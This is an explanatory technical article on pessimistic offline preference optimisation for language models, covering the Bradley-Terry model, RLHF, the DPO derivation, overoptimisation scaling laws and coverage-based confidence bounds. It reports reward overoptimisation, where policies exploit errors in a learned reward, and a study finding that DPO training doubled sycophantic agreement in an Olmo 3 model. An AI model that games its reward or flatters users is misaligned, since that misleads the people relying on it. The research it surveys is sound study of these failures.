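# Pessimistic offline policy optimisation from preference data

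## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Pessimistic offline policy optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model, or any other system that chooses among responses, from a fixed set of judgements that one response is better than another. "Offline" means that all the judgements are collected before training. "Pessimistic" means that the method evaluates a candidate model by a low estimate of its quality that is still consistent with the judgements, whereas ordinary methods use only the best-fitting estimate. This caution is useful because the judgements provide fairly good evidence about the quality of some responses and almost none about others. A model trained hard to maximise the best-fitting estimate therefore drifts towards responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

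### The data

A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. Training from preferences usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

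The preference data are $N$ records $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each holding a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. Both responses come from a distribution called the data policy, and a person or another language model picks the better one. In the simplest case, the data policy and the reference policy are the same model, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) assume in their theory in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In practice, the data policy may be unknown. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a common public dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a small open model on it cannot look up how probable those responses were under the models that wrote them. Rafailov,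 Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had the same problem with Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues, whose responses came from an unknown model, so they made a substitute reference policy by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the winning responses.

During offline training, the policy may generate new responses and a learned function may score them, but no new preference labels can be collected. An error in the learned score can therefore persist to the end of training, because there are no later comparisons to reveal it.

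### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that a label is a noisy reading of the difference between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

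Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the better response has a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point in the gap multiplies the better response's odds of being preferred by $e$, about 2.7.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding any amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone to the rewards of all its responses leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by such an $f(x)$, and they prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective. The ambiguity is therefore harmless, and direct training makes use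 of it.

However, the model cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Log-odds add along a chain, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time under the model. The model also cannot represent a cycle, since "A usually beats B, B usually beats C, C usually beats A" would require $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$. Three raters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this cycle, with each response beating the next by two votes to one. A preference model that gives each pair its own probability, without deriving it from scores, can represent such a cycle.

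The labels can also depend on something the learner does not see, such as who the rater was. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in this case, rewards fitted to uniformly drawn pairs rank responses by their average chance of winning a comparison (the Borda count), which may differ from ranking them by their average value to the raters. If 60% of raters slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the fitted reward ranks A above B, however strongly the minority prefers B.

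Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, showed that training on truthful comparisons can make an accurate model much less accurate. Their model predicted the outcomes of a simulated robot pushing a cube, and its hazard probabilities on unseen layouts were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it on comparisons in which a judge named whichever of two candidate outcomes was nearer to what had happened. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the enumerated simulation of that condition. More comparisons did not help, because the distorted distribution is the optimum of the loss. The result comes from one task, one small model and one judge, but it matters for pessimism because caution about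 scarce data does not correct an error that remains when data are plentiful.

### Fitting a reward, then maximising it

The older route from comparisons to a policy goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically the SFT model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. In the form of a loss to minimise, this is

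$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A simple case shows how such a fit can mislead. Suppose two responses, whose rewards can take any value, are compared $n$ times, and one wins $k$ times. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between its reward and the other's is $\log\frac{k}{n-k}$. If the true gap is 1 and the better response wins three of four comparisons, the fitted gap is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, which is close. But the better response has a 29% chance of winning all four, and then the fitted gap is infinite. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, and theoretical analyses cap the reward, so the fitted gap stays finite, but a handful of labels can still make it very large.

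In the second step the developers maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual optimiser is a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores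 them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

### The optimum in closed form

This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. Fix a prompt, let $r$ be any reward function, and rearrange:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] \\
\Longleftrightarrow\ &\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big] && \text{divide by } -\beta \\
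\Longleftrightarrow\ &\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big] && \text{since } r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}
\end{aligned}
$$

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. It is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that:

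$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Writing the last line of the rearrangement in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Under this formula, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. At $\beta=0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the odds of picking it become $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. Such a strong preference is correct under the objective if the reward gap is real, but the policy has the same preference if the gap comes from a few lucky labels.

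### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets round the sum by running the formula backwards. Let $\rho_\pi(x,y)=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the factor by which a policy $\pi$ makes a response more or less likely than the reference policy does. Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

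$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is exactly the kind of constant that the Bradley-Terry model ignores, and it cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)
&=\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)-\beta\log Z(x)\\
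&=\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_l).
\end{aligned}
$$

Now put this difference into the maximum-likelihood loss for rewards, and write the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

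Training requires only the log-probabilities of the recorded responses under the policy and the reference model. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight starts at one half, when the policy and reference coincide. It approaches 1 for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly by a wide margin and 0 for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

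The change of variables loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member with the form of an implicit reward. Minimising the DPO loss over all policies is therefore equivalent to minimising the reward-model loss over all rewards and then solving the KL-regularised problem exactly. With finite networks and imperfect optimisers, the two methods can produce different policies, and their statistical merits then differ.

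The loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6*, a teaching text on DPO, that training can lower the loss while the winner's probability falls, provided the loser's falls faster. The probability removed from both must go to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

### Both routes trust the fitted reward

RLHF puts the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ into the objective as if it were the true reward $r^*$. DPO does not compute $\hat r$ explicitly, but its solution is the optimal policy for the same $\hat r$. Barla and colleagues centre their criticism on this and illustrate it with two responses. Suppose $a_1$ has a slightly higher fitted reward than $a_2$, but its estimate is far less certain. A method that maximises $\hat r$ chooses $a_1$, even though $a_2$ is the more sensible choice. The KL term weakens this preference but does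 not reverse it. With a fitted gap of 0.1, $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, $a_1$ still gets 73% of the probability.

The KL penalty does not supply the missing caution, because it ignores how much data supports each fitted reward. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, two responses with the same reference probability and the same fitted reward get the same probability, even if one reward was estimated from a thousand comparisons and the other from a single comparison. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, which is at best a rough proxy for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues argue that this proxy is too weak, and that the policy should be chosen using the most pessimistic view of the rewards that the data support. Guarantees for such methods depend on how well the data cover the one policy the method aims to match (its concentrability coefficient), whereas guarantees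 for ordinary methods usually depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when true quality stalls or falls while the learned reward, or the training objective, keeps improving. Huang and colleagues stress that it differs from ordinary overfitting because it arises from responses that the data do not cover. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well, because they come from the same data policy as the training pairs, and still be badly wrong about the responses that the trained policy generates.

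Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

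They also found formulas for the curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed $d(a-bd)$. This peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it followed $d(a-b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies did better. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. The penalty acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

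In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct training overoptimises too, a possibility raised in the original DPO paper. The win rates of DPO and two related methods rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference, often within a single pass through the data.

What Gao and colleagues left open was how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer for a simplified world in which the rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant to any one prompt, no method can improve the average reward by more than

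$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The policy's gain in reward is capped by the lower of two limits, one set by its KL budget and the other by its data. A policy that stays within KL divergence $K$ of a reference that ignores reward can gain at most $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$. The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. If rewards are normally distributed, the best exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$, so raising $pM$ from ten thousand to a million raises the data limit by only about a fifth. This suggests letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

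The square-root-of-a-logarithm law also held outside the simplified setting. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts, and their law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the results. A bound of this kind also holds for pessimistic methods, because pessimism can prevent the decline in performance past the curve's peak but cannot add information missing from the comparisons.

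### Where developers use offline preference training now

Preference training once made up nearly all of a language model's training after pretraining and SFT, but it is now one stage among several. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists it beside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks answers to maths or coding problems. He cites estimates that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, takes 55% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026, up from 5% at the start of 2024. The offline preference stage uses little compute by comparison, and developers, especially those of open models, still use it.

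*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes such a stage. The reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO data cover 200,000 prompts, and no one judges the individual pairs. For every prompt, the winner is a response from Qwen3 32B and the loser is a response from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, because the larger model is presumed to reason better. Further SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between good and bad responses still helped. In the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised scores from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. It lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6, but reinforcement learning later raised it above its earlier level.

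Reports from 2026 show the same stage in many variants:

| Model | Offline preference stage |
|---|---|
| *Fanar 2.0* (2026), Arabic | DPO on 280,000 pairs, some built from responses that users had disliked |
| *EngGPT2* (2026) | DPO-style training after SFT |
| *Apertus 1.5* (2026), 70B | DPO on a static dataset, followed by online DPO; the 8B model gets online DPO alone |
| *Limite 1B* (2026) | One pass of DPO after distillation from a teacher, with the implicit reward averaged over response length |

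The practice extends beyond text. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports on leading image generators and found that they had converged on using DPO together with an online reinforcement learning method in the last stage of training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a preference mix for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The mix contains 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. After DPO, the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone. The strong-against-weak pairs record little beyond which model wrote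 each response, and all their responses come from Qwen, so they provide no direct evidence about the responses that Olmo itself would write.

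## Data coverage and lower confidence bounds

A case with three responses shows when pessimism helps.

### Choosing between three responses

Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, C beats B in 3 of 4, and nobody compares A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated reward gap between A or C and B is the log-odds of beating B, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/w+1/l}$ after $w$ wins and $l$ losses.

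| Response | Record against B | Estimated gap over B | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 wins, 27 losses | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| C | 3 wins, 1 loss | 1.10 | 1.15 | -1.21 |

A greedy learner uses the best-fitting estimate and picks C, while a pessimistic learner uses the last column and picks A. At its present win rate, C would need about 70 comparisons to overtake A in that column.

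C's record is weak evidence because a response exactly as good as B wins at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. If ten such responses are each compared four times with B, there is a 98% chance that at least one looks better than A. The greedy learner then picks whichever had the most luck. This gets worse with more candidates, and a language model has an enormous number of them.

Pessimism can also make the learner pass over a better option. If C is really 3 points better than B, the pessimistic learner gives up about 2 points by choosing A. It chooses A because four comparisons are too few to rule out that C is worthless.

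The same idea is older in problems where the learner observes noisy rewards directly. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, describe the standard rule for a table of $S$ prompts and $K$ responses. For each prompt $x$, the learner picks the response $y$ with the largest

$$\hat r(x,y)-b\sqrt{\frac{\log(SK/\delta)}{n(x,y)}},$$

where $\hat r$ is the average observed reward, $n(x,y)$ the number of observations, $b$ a constant and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. The logarithm is needed because the lower bounds must all hold at once. A bound of two standard errors is too high about 2.3% of the time, so among 1,000 responses about 23 bounds would be too high, and the learner might well select one of them. About 3.9 standard errors are enough to make all 1,000 bounds hold together with 95% probability.

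### Measuring coverage

The standard error describes one response. For a whole policy, theorists use a concentrability coefficient. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, define it as the average, over the policy's own responses, of the ratio between the policy's probability and the data policy's:

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}\right].$$

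The data policy itself has coefficient 1, the lowest possible value. A policy that always picks a response with data probability 0.1 has coefficient 10, and at data probability 0.001 the coefficient is 1,000. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two responses has coefficient $0.5\times 5+0.5\times 500=252.5$, so rare responses dominate the average. (The coefficient is also 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the data policy, which some later methods penalise directly.)

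This average matters because it limits how much an error can grow when the learner moves from the data to the policy. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in the estimated reward. Reweighting the data policy and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|
=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{data}}}|e|\right]
\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{data}}}\Big)^2\right]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[e^2]}
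=\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[e^2]}.
$$

The average error under the policy can be up to about 3 times the root-mean-square error on the data when the coverage coefficient is 10, and up to about 32 times when it is 1,000.

The single-policy coefficient is $C^\pi$ for the comparator, the policy that the learner wants to match. The all-policy coefficient is the largest $C^\pi$ of any policy in the class. In the A, B, C example, the 104 comparisons contain 208 responses, of which 100 are A and 4 are C. Always choosing A has coefficient 2.1, while always choosing C has coefficient 52, which is also the all-policy coefficient. For a language model, the all-policy coefficient is usually extremely large because the class includes policies that favour responses the data policy would almost never produce.

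Some authors use the largest ratio instead of the average. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced the single-policy version of that definition in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. If the largest ratio for the optimal policy is $C^\star$, at least a fraction $1/C^\star$ of the data must be optimal choices. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) notes that this condition is strictly weaker than requiring coverage everywhere.

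### Why covering one policy is enough

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\hat V(\pi)$ the learner's estimate, $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest estimate and $\pi^\star$ the comparator. Adding and subtracting the estimates splits the value gap into three terms, as Li and colleagues set out:

$$
V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)=
\underbrace{V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\pi^\star)}_{\text{error on the comparator}}
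+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\le 0}
+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of the learned policy}}.
$$

The middle term cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last term is the main risk for a greedy learner. The learner chose $\hat\pi$ for its high estimate, so that estimate is likely to be too high. Since $\hat\pi$ could be any policy in the class, bounding this term in advance requires accurate estimates for every policy, and the bound therefore depends on the all-policy coefficient.

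If $\hat V$ is a valid lower bound for every policy, the last term cannot be positive either. Only the first remains:

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\le V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\pi^\star).$$

The right-hand side depends only on how tight the lower bound is for the comparator. A policy that the data cover poorly may have a very loose lower bound, but this only makes the learner less likely to choose it.

In the example, suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and C is no better than B. For the greedy learner, which picks C, the three terms are 0.01, -0.11 and 1.10, which add up to a loss of 1 point. Nearly all of it comes from overestimating C. The pessimistic learner's lower bounds for A and C, 0.54 and -1.21, are both valid here, so its loss against A is at most $1-0.54=0.46$. Its actual loss is zero because it picks A.

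The inequality holds for every comparator policy at once, so the learned policy should do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, whether or not that policy is the best one. But the guarantee is only relative to what the data cover. If a good response never appears in the data, and nothing links its reward to those of other responses, a policy that picks it has an infinite coefficient and the bound is vacuous. Pessimistic training on mediocre responses can find the best of them, but nothing in the method leads it to better ones.

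The guarantee also fails if the lower bound is invalid. The usual proofs assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the class of reward functions contains the true one. Cyclic preferences, for example, violate the first assumption.

A greedy learner also does well in some settings. With a KL penalty, training can output only policies of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no such policy makes a response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. When the data come from the reference policy, $e^{R/\beta}$ therefore caps the coefficient of every such policy. With $R=1$, the cap is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a similar result for online learning, where new labels arrive during training. It shows that greedy sampling's total loss grows only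 logarithmically with the number of rounds, though the bound has an extra factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. Pessimism therefore matters most when the KL penalty is weak.

Greedy choice can also succeed with enough data on a fixed problem. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) analyses a method that ranks responses by their estimated rewards and proves that its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The speed depends on the inferior response that is hardest to rule out. This difficulty is the variance of the response's estimated gap to the best response, divided by the square of the true gap. A single bad response with few comparisons can therefore slow the whole method, the weakness that pessimism removes.

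### Linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied the lower-bound argument to preference data. They assume a linear reward $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ a vector of unknown weights. For a language model, $\phi$ could be the output of the network with its last layer removed.

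A comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses' features. Let $z_i$ be that difference in the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons. The matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top$$

records which directions in feature space the comparisons have tested, and how often. Zhu and colleagues fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

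$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2,\qquad
f=c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the length of $\theta$, $c$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward gaps. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and long in the others.

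The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value over all $\theta$ in the ellipsoid. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the policy's average feature vector and $v$ for a fixed reference vector. The minimum then has a closed form:

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that grows when $\bar\phi_\pi-v$ points in a direction that the data barely cover. For the three responses above, let B have features $(0,0)$, A $(1,0)$ and C $(0,1)$, with $v=\phi(\text{B})$ and $\lambda=0$. The norm in the penalty is then 1.02 for A and 5.10 for C, the same factor of five as between their standard errors.

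The three-term argument now gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the highest $\hat J$ falls short of $\pi^\star$ by at most

$$2f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v)\big\|.$$

The norm serves as a single-policy coefficient in feature space. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that must work on every problem with the same coverage can improve on this guarantee's dependence on $d$, $n$ and the coverage norm by more than a constant factor.

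The reference vector is needed because a reward's absolute level can't be learned from comparisons. In one of their examples, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so with $v=0$ the penalty on both becomes arbitrarily large as $\lambda$ shrinks. Setting $v$ to one response's features cancels the first coordinate, which both responses share.

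The choice of $v$ does not change the ranking under any single $\theta$, but it can change which response wins after the penalty. If $v$ is the feature vector of C instead of B, C scores exactly 0 and A scores $-0.10-2\times1.18=-2.46$, so the pessimistic learner picks C. The penalty now discourages moving away from C, even though there is hardly any evidence about C. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, which here is that of B.

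They also construct a problem on which plain maximum likelihood fails however many comparisons there are. The true weights are $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | -0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | -1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of response 1 with response 2, and one comparison of response 2 with response 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted first weight is positive, so responses 1 and 2 look better than 3 and 4. The greedy learner then picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 point compared with response 4. More comparisons between 1 and 2 cannot correct the mistake, because the first feature cancels in each of them. The greedy learner's expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

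The pessimistic learner uses response 3 as its reference point. For responses 1 and 2, the norm in the penalty grows like $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $f$, so the penalty never shrinks. Response 4 differs from response 3 by $(0,1,0)$, which is also the difference between responses 1 and 2. Since $n-1$ comparisons in the data measure that direction, the penalty on response 4 vanishes as $n$ grows, and the learner's loss falls at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues found the same difference between the two methods when they simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times.

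Response 4 appears in none of the comparisons. The data cover it only because the reward is linear, so a feature adds the same amount in every response that has it. A reward model can extend coverage to new responses, but only as far as its assumptions about features are correct.

The shape of the confidence set also affects the bound. For linear rewards that the learner observes directly, Li and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a box (after rescaling by $\Sigma^{1/2}$). Up to logarithmic factors, the box's bound is never worse. If the comparator depends on only one of 4,096 rescaled directions, the ellipsoid's bound contains a factor of $\sqrt{4096}=64$ that the box's bound lacks.

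### General reward functions and whole responses

Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build the confidence set directly from the likelihood. They first find the best-fitting reward $\hat r$ in a class $\mathcal G$, and then keep every reward that explains the labels almost as well:

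$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{i=1}^N\log P_r(o_i)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^N\log P_{\hat r}(o_i)-\zeta\Big\},$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th label and $\zeta$ is the tolerance. The policy is the one with the best worst case over this set, relative to a reference distribution $\mu$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]\Big).$$

In the A, B, C example with $\mu$ always picking B and $\zeta=2$, the smallest gap over B in the likelihood set is 0.56 for A and -1.00 for C, close to the bounds from standard errors. The likelihood set also works where the standard-error formula fails. If C had won all four comparisons, its estimated gap would be infinite, but its lower bound would be only 0.43, and the learner would still choose A. After a fifth straight win, C's bound would rise to 0.71 and the learner would choose C. The tolerance $\zeta$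 therefore determines how much evidence the learner needs. In the theory, it grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions in $\mathcal G$.

Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by asking how wrong a reward function can be about the comparator while staying accurate on the data:

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta^*(y,y')-\Delta_r(y,y'))^2\big]}}\right\},$$

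where $\Delta_r(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')$ and $\Delta^*$ is the same difference under the true reward. When $\mu$ is one of the distributions that produced the data, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the comparator's largest probability ratio. It can be much smaller when the reward class generalises well. With high probability, the value gap is at most a constant times

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

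where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope.

When the comparator is $\mu$, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as $\mu$ whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. If $\mu$ is chosen from the data, training should therefore not make the policy worse than the responses it learned from.

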